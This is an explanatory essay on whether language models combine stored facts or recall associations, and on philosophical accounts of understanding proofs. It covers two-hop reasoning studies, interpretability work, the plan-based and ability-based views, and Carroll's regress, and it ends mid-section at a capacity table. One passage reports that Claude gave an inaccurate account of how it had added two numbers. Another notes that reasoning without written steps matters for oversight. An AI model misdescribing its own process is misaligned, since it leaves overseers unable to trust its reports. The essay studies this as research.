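# Understanding inferences versus storing facts in language models

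## Stored facts, inferences and the question about language models

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it mainly to get answers to questions. Some of those answers are stated in the training text. Others may never have been written down, but they follow from facts that were. Researchers disagree about whether language models infer these answers or only repeat associations from their training.

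*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model could reach the right answer, Yoko Ono, in two ways. Pages about the song often name her too, so the model may have learned a direct link between the song and her name during training. It could then recall that link much as it recalls the capital of France, without using the fact that John Lennon performed the song. Or it could combine two separately stored facts, that Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Both ways produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

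### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt (the text that the user supplies) into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, so the numbers at "Imagine" can reflect the word "performer" before it. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, often called an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

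The numbers that flow through the layers are activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Each layer transforms them according to its parameters. The parameters are a much larger set of numbers, which training gradually adjusts until the network is good at predicting the next token in its training text. After training, they stay the same for every prompt. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, reports that its model V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. Models have far fewer layers than parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running a later model of the same family, lists 40 layers.

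In the standard design, the activations for each token pass through those layers once, in order. For the Lennon question, Balesni and colleagues point out that the network can find the performer and then the performer's spouse in a single pass only if the fact about the song is stored in an earlier layer than the fact about Lennon's marriage. If the network identifies Lennon only at layer 20 and the fact about his spouse is stored at layer 10, the pass has already gone through the layer it needed. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a workable order. The true share is probably higher, since a network may store the same fact in more than one place.

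A model can avoid this constraint by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Once it has written that John Lennon performed the song, his name is part of the input from the first layer when the model computes the next token, so the fact about his spouse can be stored in any layer. In latent reasoning, the network computes the intermediate steps internally without writing them down. To test for it, researchers make the model answer immediately, which is difficult with recent models that write long chains of thought by default. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, could not turn off written reasoning in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and so counted any response that included it as wrong. The model still answered up to 60% of such questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for the older GPT-4.

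### What storing a fact means here

Nowhere in an ordinary transformer is there a list of facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, point out that the design has no built-in look-up operation, so the network must "simulate retrieval through computation". Merely recognising a name that spans several tokens uses up several early layers. They added an actual table, called Engram, which the network consults using the last few tokens as the key, and compared the result with a model of equal size and computing cost. Scores rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Their explanation for the larger gain in reasoning is that the early layers no longer had to reconstruct names, which left more of the stack free for other work. On that account recall and inference compete for the same layers, and it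 would be a mistake to picture a transformer as a filing cabinet with a separate reasoner beside it. (V4.1 Flash does carry an Engram table, of 196 billion parameters, but it is an exception.)

Since there is no list to inspect, researchers define storage by what the network does. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) treats a set of facts as a function from keys to values, and counts the set as stored if the network gives the correct value the top score for every key. This definition doesn't specify where the facts are. Much of the evidence points to the feed-forward parts of the layers, the MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed on a small scale that a transformer's facts can be edited by swapping in a different MLP.

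Stored facts are harder to identify in models trained on ordinary text. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes findings from several research groups that different sets of parameters can encode the same fact, that a paraphrase can change the answer, and that a model trained on "A is B" may fail when the question starts from B. Saying that a model has a fact therefore always means that it gives the fact when asked in a particular way. A test that first checks the single facts and then the combination is imprecise for the same reason.

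A model's parameters can also hold only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of between 2 and 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. If those estimates apply to V4-Pro, its parameters can hold roughly 3 to 6 trillion bits, or between a tenth and a fifth of a bit for each token of its training text. That is much too little to store the text word for word, so the model must have kept some things and dropped or compressed others. These figures don't show whether it kept a direct link from song to spouse.

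### Hops, bridge entities and shortcuts

An atomic fact is a single stored relation between two things, such as "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, and treat the relation as a function that takes the subject to the object. The example then becomes:

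performer(Imagine) = John Lennon

spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono

spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

Each application of a function is a hop, one step in a chain where the answer to one question becomes the subject of the next. John Lennon, whom the question never mentions, is the bridge entity that joins the two hops. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a chain of k hops starts from an entity e₀ and applies a relation at each step, eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), until it reaches the answer eₖ. Every entity between e₀ and eₖ is a bridge entity. A function has to return one value, so Yang and colleagues used only relations that have a single object or one object much better known than the rest. Lennon married twice, so the stock example relies on the second condition.

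A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the intended steps. The direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono is one. Guessing is another if most questions of one type have the same few popular answers, and Greenblatt chose question types for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. A less obvious case in the same work is the question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" Writers so often put "17th US president" next to "Andrew Johnson" that the phrase is practically another name for him, which makes the question closer to one hop than the two it appears to need. The number of hops therefore depends partly on what the network has stored and can't be determined from the wording alone.

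The source of the facts also matters. They may be in the parameters, learned during training, or in the prompt. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls questions that rely on the parameters closed-book, and questions that come with the relevant text open-book. If the prompt states that Lennon performed the song and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono, the network doesn't need to retrieve either fact from its feed-forward layers, and attention can reach both statements at once. Combining the facts is then much easier, and may require only string matching, as it did when Greenblatt supplied a complete table for every hop. String matching requires no knowledge of the subject. Success on open-book questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model would combine two facts it learned months apart in training, from unrelated documents.

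### Evidence from answers and evidence from inside

Behavioural evidence comes from giving a model text and observing its answers, their probabilities, and how they shift when the prompt changes. It takes little effort to collect, and it is the only kind available to outsiders when a company keeps its model's parameters private. Balesni and colleagues warn that it can mislead, because a model may answer correctly by using a shortcut, or incorrectly because the test is artificial and has little in common with how the model learned its other facts.

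A written chain of thought is also behaviour, though it can look like a record of the model's internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. It found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the correct answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1, which is valid but is not the method the network had used.

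Internal evidence comes from the model's activations. Researchers can look for a pattern that represents a concept, and they can change that pattern mid-computation to see how the answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example of both, using a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor Claude's answer, but the researchers found a pattern for it partway through the layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

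The replacement is the strongest evidence here. A network that got its 8 from a direct link between webs and eight legs might still produce a pattern for "spider" as a by-product, but then swapping the pattern should have made no difference. Internal evidence also has its own weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools.

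### Two extreme positions and the ground between them

One extreme view is that language models store only associations. On this view, a model answers a chained question correctly only by recall or a lucky guess, and a model that seems to reason has already seen the question or a very similar one. In favour of this view, models often give both single facts correctly but still fail to combine them when they have to answer immediately. The opposite view is that models understand how facts connect, storing each fact once and using it wherever it applies. Results like the spider experiment support this view, although joining two facts is much simpler than understanding a derivation, which requires seeing what each step contributes to the whole.

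Neither view has to be true of everything a model does. Yang and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single procedure governs a model's predictions, and expected several to contribute at once, from matching words that often occur together to following a chain of facts. Balesni and colleagues cite later work that supports this, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits in the same network (a circuit is a group of components that work together on a task). A model might join facts about countries and capitals but rely on stored links for songs and spouses, or do some of each in producing one answer. The evidence so far favours such a mixture, and most of the useful work is on how often a model joins facts and which kinds of facts it joins.

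### Why the answer matters

Whether a model infers its conclusions or stores them affects how it can be corrected. Suppose an engineer edits a model's parameters to change a single atomic fact because someone has remarried. If the model works out chained answers from their parts, every conclusion that depends on the fact should change too. If it stored those conclusions separately, they stay the same, and Yang and colleagues note that editing the base facts would then never be enough. The distinction also matters for overseeing AI systems, because if models had to write out their steps to combine facts, people could read those steps and catch bad reasoning. Balesni and colleagues therefore studied two-hop questions partly to find out how far latent reasoning, which has no written steps, can go.

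The broadest consequence concerns combinations of facts that do not appear in a model's training text. Chains of facts quickly outnumber the facts themselves. If each of a thousand people has twenty relations that lead to someone else in the group, there are 20,000 atomic facts, 400,000 two-hop chains and 8 million three-hop chains. Training text may well state most of the atomic facts, but it will state only a small fraction of the chains, so the model has no stored link to recall for the rest. A model that combines facts could still answer, while one that only recalls them would have to guess, possibly in the same fluent and confident prose. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combined facts reliably when the second hop stayed within the range covered by training and failed when it fell outside, even though they had both single facts right. A user who checks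 each fact separately and finds both correct therefore still does not know whether the model will combine them.

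## Knowing that a derivation holds and understanding how its steps connect

To answer a two-hop question, a model has to make one connection. A mathematical proof may contain hundreds, and a reader can check each of them and still have little idea why the proof works. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some readers are content once they have checked every inference, but most also want to know why the inferences "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Until they know, he said, the steps look arbitrary to them. Nicolas Bourbaki, a pen name shared by a group of mostly French mathematicians, wrote in 1950 that a reader who has only checked the deductions has not really understood the proof, and must also look for the ideas that led someone to build this chain of deductions rather than another.

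Neither remark explains what this further understanding is, or how an observer could tell whether a reader has it. Philosophers have since tried to explain it in terms of plans or abilities.

### One theorem, two proofs

The philosopher and logician Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates the difference with the theorem that if two whole numbers x and y are each the sum of two squares, so is their product xy. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

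One proof expands the brackets. Suppose x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then:

xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this proof, which also gives a formula for the two squares. But the third line subtracts 2abcd and then adds it back, for no apparent reason except that it helps. Avigad says the proof "leaves the result mysterious".

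The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. Since −i is also a square root of −1, and the rules of arithmetic treat the two alike, any correct calculation stays correct if one replaces i by −i throughout. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Now define the norm of a Gaussian integer α as α times its conjugate:

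N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Norms also multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · conj(αβ) = α · conj(α) · β · conj(β) = N(α)N(β)

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is again a sum of two squares.

This proof also explains the odd step in the algebra. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the algebraic proof squares ac − bd and ad + bc. It explains the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares as well. The product of 2 + i and 3 + 2i is 4 + 7i, which gives 4² + 7². Replacing 2 + i with its conjugate, which has the same norm, changes the product to 8 + i, which gives 8² + 1². A reader of the algebraic proof could find the second pair by changing the sign of b, but that proof gives no reason to try it.

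Both proofs are valid and establish the same theorem, so a reader who has checked either one knows that the theorem is true, and anything the Gaussian proof adds must be something other than that knowledge. Avigad mentions the "aha moment" it tends to produce, but a feeling of insight is poor evidence of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are often badly wrong. A student can also work through the Gaussian proof line by line and miss its point, so although some proofs make understanding easier, they don't guarantee it.

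### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

*Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) gives the fullest account of what such a reader achieves, starting from the remarks by Poincaré and Bourbaki. Hamami and Morris propose that a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan underlying it. They take the idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes it as a network of intentions in which a broad one, such as building a house, leads to narrower ones, such as digging the foundations. They first applied it to mathematics in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2020).

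Every intention in a proof is to establish some conclusion from some hypotheses. A person can carry out an intention "to infer" with a single deduction. An intention "to show" takes more than that, so the person has to break it down into an ordered set of narrower intentions, called a subplan. Hamami and Morris call the thinking that leads from an intention to its subplan practical reasoning, because it is reasoning about what to do. The plan of a proof is an ordered tree in which each node is an intention of one of these two types. The root is the intention to show the theorem, and the children of a node form its subplan.

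Their worked example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some integer k, and n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k) = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is even too. So n² + 3n is always even. Written out in full, the tree is:

```
SHOW n² + 3n is even, for any integer n
    SHOW n² + 3n is even, if n is even
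        INFER n = 2k for some integer k
        SHOW n² + 3n is even, from n = 2k
            INFER n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k)
            SHOW n² + 3n is even, from that equation
                INFER n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k)
                INFER n² + 3n is even
    SHOW n² + 3n is even, if n is odd
        INFER n = 2k + 1 for some integer k
        SHOW n² + 3n is even, from n = 2k + 1
            INFER n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1)
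            SHOW n² + 3n is even, from that equation
                INFER n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2)
                INFER n² + 3n is even
    INFER n² + 3n is even for any integer n
```

The tree has sixteen nodes, nine of type "to infer" and seven of type "to show". To check the proof, a reader goes through the nine inferences from top to bottom and confirms that each is valid. To understand it, she must also meet two conditions. The tracking condition is that she can reconstruct the tree by noticing each point where the author turned an aim into narrower aims, and what those aims were. The rationality condition is that she can reproduce, by her own practical reasoning, the decision behind each of the seven subplans. The decision at the top, to treat even and odd numbers separately, is a standard method for statements about all integers, and most of the rest is routine algebra.

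Planning a proof and checking it also follow different orders. The last inference in the written proof combines the even and odd cases, but it belongs to the first decision in the plan. Hamami and Morris compare this to planning a flight, where taking a bus to the airport is one of the first things a traveller does, even though she chooses which bus near the end of her planning.

Because the plan is a tree, we can locate the part a reader has failed to understand. She may follow the even case but not the odd one, or see how the proof divides without seeing why. Hamami and Morris measure the degree of understanding by the share of the plan that a reader has reconstructed, perhaps with more weight on the harder decisions. How much she must reconstruct for us to say that she understands the proof depends on the context, and they leave the values to empirical study.

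Their main test case is a proof about finite groups that is easy to check but hard to understand. A group is, roughly, a set with a multiplication, in which one element, written 1, leaves the others unchanged and every element has an inverse. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of elements n, then the number of solutions to xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. James McKay's 1959 proof starts with all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, since the first p − 1 entries can be anything and determine the last. McKay then puts two lists in the same class if one is a rotation of the other. A class contains one list if all its entries are equal, and p lists otherwise. Let r be the number of single-list classes, which is also the number of solutions, and let s be the number of larger classes. Then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it must divide r.

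A reader may accept all of that and still wonder why anyone would think of lists and rotations. McKay's introduction explains this with the case p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, 1 appears exactly once in each row. Away from the diagonal the 1s come in pairs, because if ab = 1 then ba = 1. So if the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal must be even too, and those mark the solutions to x² = 1. In the six-element group that Hamami and Morris use, four of the 1s lie on the diagonal and two lie off it. Lists of p elements generalise the pairs, and rotating a list generalises swapping a and b. On the plan-based account, the puzzled reader had failed to reproduce the top decision in the tree, and the case p = 2 gives her what she needs to do so. This explanation is convincing for this proof, but it is only one example, and Hamami and Morris chose it.

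Readers can reconstruct a plan for a proof even if nobody planned it. The author may have found the proof by luck, and readers of a language model's proof can proceed as if a rational planner had written it. Hamami and Morris apply this idea to a short proof by induction from a model called NaturalProver. Their account explains how people understand the model's proof, but it gives no reason to think that the model understood it, since the plan a reader reconstructs may have played no part in producing the text.

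### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad starts from what people mean when they say that someone understands something. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems she can apply. On this view, understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities to reason with it successfully. Avigad intends the account to apply to anything that has these abilities, including students, computer programs, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians.

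For proofs, Avigad published a list of eleven such abilities in 2008, which Hamami and Morris reproduce. Each turns easily into a question that one could put to a person or a machine. For the Gaussian proof, eight of the questions might be these:

| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defend a step | Why does N(αβ) equal N(α)N(β)? | The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. |
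| Outline the proof | How does it go, in one sentence? | Sums of two squares are norms, and a product of norms is a norm. |
| Mark the key step | Which step is more than routine? | Seeing a² + b² as (a + bi)(a − bi). |
| Motivate a construction | Why bring i into a question about whole numbers? | It lets a² + b² factor, and the theorem is about products. |
| Locate a hypothesis | What if only one of the numbers is a sum of two squares? | The theorem can fail: 2 is such a sum, but 3 is not, and nor is 6. |
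| Adapt the method | Does the theorem also hold for numbers of the form a² + 2b²? | Yes. Use a + b√−2 in place of a + bi. |
| Recast the proof | Can you prove it without i? | Expand the brackets and regroup. |
| Compute an instance | 5 = 2² + 1² and 29 = 5² + 2². What about 145? | (2 + i)(5 + 2i) = 8 + 9i, so 145 = 8² + 9². |

(The philosophical literature on AI already uses the list: Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, draw on three of the abilities to argue that an internal model of states and transitions falls short of understanding.)

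One objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding. Researchers in mathematics education often distinguish procedural knowledge, which lets a student carry out calculations, from conceptual knowledge, which explains why she can cope with unfamiliar ones. Avigad replies that abilities can provide this explanation if they are described in enough detail. For instance, the ability to add long numbers depends on the ability to add single digits and to keep track of place value. The list of relevant abilities is open-ended and has no pass mark, which is a harder problem for anyone designing a test. Avigad accepts this because ordinary talk of understanding a concept is just as vague and dependent on context. The tester therefore has to choose which abilities matter, and two testers could reach different verdicts on the same student without either being wrong.

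Hamami and Morris regard the accounts as compatible because theirs describes the process of coming to understand and Avigad's describes the resulting state. But they don't accept the whole list, and trace only five of the eleven abilities to the plan, including outlining the proof, marking the key step, motivating a construction and locating a hypothesis. They assign defending a step and generalising the theorem to verification, and treat recasting, computing instances, giving examples and drawing diagrams as signs of general mathematical skill. Putting generalisation under verification seems wrong, because to get from a² + b² to a² + 2b² a person has to see the role of i in the original proof, which isn't necessary for confirming that each line is valid.

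### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

So far the contrast has been between understanding a proof and merely knowing that its conclusion follows, but understanding may itself be a richer kind of knowledge. Philosophers of science have usually assumed that it is, while several prominent epistemologists have denied it. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) defends the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

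Linda Zagzebski argued that understanding differs from knowledge because it is transparent, meaning that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. A person can, however, know something without knowing that she knows it. Grimm answers with the example of a broken refrigerator. You find it warm, notice that someone has unplugged it, and think you understand why it stopped. In fact it had short-circuited, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. You feel that you understand why it stopped, just as you would if you were right, but you don't. Understanding therefore depends on how things really are, as knowledge does.

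Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can understand a subject without knowing the facts about it. Most philosophers agree that a well-supported true belief is not knowledge if it is true only by accident. Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up an accurate history of the Comanche people's dominance of the southern plains, when nearly every other book within reach is full of errors. On his view, her beliefs are not knowledge because they are true by luck, but she still understands the history because she sees how the facts explain one another.

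Grimm replies that luck can destroy understanding too. Suppose a blacksmith heats his anvil so that chestnuts placed on it burst, and times his hammer to touch each one as it bursts. One day the anvil is cold and the hammer does break the chestnut. A passer-by concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but she would have been wrong on almost any other day, and Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands what happened. If the history book's author invented the facts and happened to get them right, the reader also lacks both knowledge and understanding. But if the author was reliable and the reader chose the book by luck, Grimm thinks the reader can have both. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children look up the capital of Austria in six different books, only one of which is correct. Most people say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the answer.

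Other philosophers agree with Grimm only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills agree with him about sources that are right by accident, but think a reliable source among unreliable ones can provide understanding without knowledge. Finnur Dellsén argues that if I correctly grasp how an engine works and then receive misleading evidence that my informant is unreliable, I may lose my knowledge, but I still understand the engine. These arguments rest largely on intuitions about cases, and experiments on people's judgements have given mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

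The dispute matters less for proofs than for history. A reader has to take facts about the Comanche on trust, whereas someone who has reconstructed a proof's plan and made its inferences has grounds for the theorem, however she came across it. Outside proofs, the dispute affects what a test could establish. If Kvanvig is right, an examiner can judge understanding from whether the person's beliefs are true and how well she connects them. On Grimm's view, the examiner also needs to know where the beliefs came from, which is a problem for a language model trained on text of very mixed reliability.

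Grimm finds a more serious difficulty for his own position in testimony. To know something is partly to assent to it, and assent seems too thin for understanding. When all the gauges in his Volkswagen go dead and a mechanic blames the ignition switch, he has excellent reason to believe it, but no idea how a bad switch could have that effect. It is the same with proofs. A teacher can tell a student that a theorem depends on one number's being divisible by another, then explain how that dependence works, and so on. The student can accept every statement on trust without seeing how the theorem depends on any of it. (Lewis Carroll made a related point in 1895, in a dialogue where adding more premises never produces the conclusion.)

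Grimm, following the philosopher James Woodward, suggests that the student lacks the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. He still counts understanding as a kind of knowledge, because some knowledge already involves more than assent. For example, a person who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because a reliable authority told her so and a person who sees why it must be true both know it, but the second has also grasped something more. On this view, understanding is knowledge that includes such a grasp. So even if Grimm is right, understanding a derivation still differs from storing its conclusion, because understanding is a richer kind of knowledge.

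Myles Burnyeat, Zagzebski and Hills doubt that one person can give another understanding simply by telling them something. Hills's reason is that understanding is a skill, and skills are hard to pass on in words. Grimm later argued the opposite with an everyday example. If you arrive late and say only "traffic", I understand at once why you are late. The example works because I already know how traffic delays people. A beginner who hears a one-sentence outline of the Gaussian proof has no comparable background, and gains little beyond a sentence to repeat. Testimony seems to convey more understanding when the hearer can already supply more of the connection.

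### Three hard cases

The accounts predict different behaviour. If understanding is reconstructing a plan, someone who understands a proof should be able to trace the purpose of any line back to the theorem. Given an aim, she should also be able to find a workable way of pursuing it without seeing the rest of the proof. This account doesn't predict how well she catches errors or draws diagrams. Avigad's account predicts that she will have a good share of the listed abilities, though no single one is essential. Grimm's account predicts that she will answer correctly about changed conditions, and it adds a requirement about sources that no answer could confirm.

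The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but understands little. Suppose such a student can recite the proof about n² + 3n perfectly. Asking her what the line n = 2k + 1 is for might show that she doesn't understand it, but she may also have memorised a commentary that gives the outline, the key step and the reason for each decision. She would then seem to satisfy the tracking condition by recall alone. She would still fail the rationality condition, which requires her to reproduce the decisions by her own reasoning, but an examiner can't tell whether the reasoning is hers.

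A new problem can distinguish a student who has memorized a proof and its commentary from one who understands the proof. Both students could be asked whether n² + 5n and n² + 4n are even for every whole number n. n² + 5n always is, but n² + 4n is 5 when n = 1. The student who understands the proof will see that when n is even, n² + kn is even for any whole number k, but when n is odd, it is even only if k is odd. The student who memorized the proof may well "prove" both claims in the same words. Language models are in much the same position as that student, because their training text contains explanations of famous proofs as well as the proofs. A good outline of a famous proof is therefore weak evidence that a model understands it.

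Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. They are the clearest case of checking without understanding. A checker does not use the tree of aims, so by Hamami and Morris's standard it understands nothing. Avigad's list gives a less clear result. A checker can in effect defend every inference, and if someone deletes a hypothesis, the check will fail at a step that needed it, which is half of what locating a hypothesis involves. But it cannot explain why the step is there. These limits do not apply to computers in general. Hamami and Morris note that practical reasoning closely resembles the "tactics" of programs that search for proofs.

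*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an opinion piece, dismisses machine-verified proofs as conveying a single bit of information, verified or not. That is true of the checker's verdict, but the proof itself contains every inference, and a patient reader might still recover a plan from it. Some proofs may be too long for this, such as the computer proofs Avigad mentions that take up terabytes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) asks what to do with a long AI proof that is verified as correct but that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem is true, but nobody could answer Poincaré's question about the order of the steps.

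Suppose the proof about n² + 3n has a misprint in the odd case, 2(2k² + 5k + 1) where it should have 2(2k² + 5k + 2). An expert doesn't notice. She knows the line is meant to show that the expression is twice a whole number, and it looks as if it does. On the plan-based account, she understands the proof but has failed to verify it. On Avigad's account, she has nearly all the relevant abilities, and probably also the ability to defend the step when challenged. If understanding strictly required true beliefs, her belief in a false equation would count against her. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a single minor false belief destroyed understanding, hardly any experts would understand their own fields.

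Some errors in a proof cannot be repaired. Suppose an author claims to prove that n² + 4n is always even. When n is odd, the expression is 4k² + 12k + 5, but the author carelessly writes it as 2(2k² + 6k + 2), which is too small by 1. The misprint in the proof about n² + 3n was also a small arithmetic error, but the corrected line still supports that proof. Here the corrected expression is odd, so the theorem is false. An expert who misses this has followed a plan that cannot succeed, like the person with the refrigerator. We can test her understanding by pointing to the faulty line in each proof and asking what follows. She should be able to repair the proof about n² + 3n and give up the one about n² + 4n, whereas a proof checker rejects both.

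## What a store of facts can and cannot do

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue contains the classic argument that the ability to infer can't be one more stored fact. If it were, a reader who knew a proof's premises but couldn't draw its conclusion would only need to learn one more fact, and a language model that failed to combine two facts would only need more training text.

### The regress

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines a reader who accepts the premises of an argument and still won't accept its conclusion. The argument comes from Euclid's first proposition, and in modern wording it runs:

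- (A) Two things that each equal a third thing equal each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) These two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. He says he hasn't yet accepted a further claim, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C, and he does once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles now thinks the Tortoise must accept Z. But that Z follows from A, B and C is another claim, D, which the Tortoise also accepts once it is in the notebook. The Tortoise then asks for E, which says that Z follows from A, B, C and D. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written 1,001 steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

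The Tortoise never rejects anything in the notebook, but he doesn't infer Z from A and B, and each new entry only describes that inference. Carroll drew no moral, and Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied in his lifetime.

Suppose a store of facts contains the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon, and an engineer adds a rule: to find the spouse of a song's performer, look up the performer, then look up that person's spouse. A program that can only return entries can return this rule but can't carry it out. Some part of the program has to use the result of the first look-up in the second, and adding entries doesn't supply that part. Logicians keep rules of inference separate from axioms for the same reason.

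### Knowing how to infer

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) retold the story with a pupil and a teacher. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this and recites it along with the premises, but he still can't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle writes that the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason."

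Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to do something. People show this knowledge by drawing valid inferences and catching fallacies, and they did both before Aristotle wrote any rules down. Someone can also recite a rule without being able to apply it. A strong chess player could teach a weak one every maxim she knows, and he might still play badly because he can't see which maxim fits the position.

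Another of Ryle's examples is close to a two-hop question. A man has memorised a list of road distances that includes Oxford to Henley. Someone tells him how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, but he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says the man has only "museum-possession" of the memorised distance, as opposed to "workshop-possession". Workshop-possession is a stricter standard than the one researchers use for neural networks, which counts a fact as stored if the network returns it when asked. A model that returns both single facts but can't combine them meets only the researchers' standard.

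Intellectualists think that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes an intellectualist reply to Ryle that draws on Jason Stanley's work. On this view, the pupil doesn't really understand C, the sentence "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true", because understanding "if" partly consists in being disposed to accept the conclusion once one accepts the premises. A pupil who did understand C would go on to infer Z, and the regress would never start. The reply depends on inferentialism, a theory of meaning that many philosophers reject. Even if the reply is right, a machine can store the sentence C without grasping it, so the engineer still has to supply the readiness to infer Z.

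In Carroll's regress, the Tortoise could still have accepted Z on trust, as he accepted C and D, and recited it correctly from then on. Likewise, a store of facts that can't infer anything may hold conclusions that someone else has inferred, so it matters how many conclusions there are.

### Counting the conclusions

If there are E entities and R relations, and each relation leads from every entity to exactly one other, there are E·R atomic facts. A chain of k hops can start from any entity and follow any relation at each step, so there are E·Rᵏ chains. With 1,000 entities and 20 relations, these formulas give the figures quoted earlier for a thousand people. Storing the answer to one chain takes about 10 bits, because the answer is one of 1,000 entities.

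Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured how many bits a parameter can hold. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts and searched for the smallest that could learn every fact in a set. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest models held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the store for 1,000 entities and 20 relations grows like this:

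| Hops | Chains | Parameters to store every answer | Parameters to join facts, with one copy of the facts per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |
| 2 | 400,000 | 2 million | 0.2 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 40 million | 0.3 million |
| 4 | 160 million | 800 million | 0.4 million |

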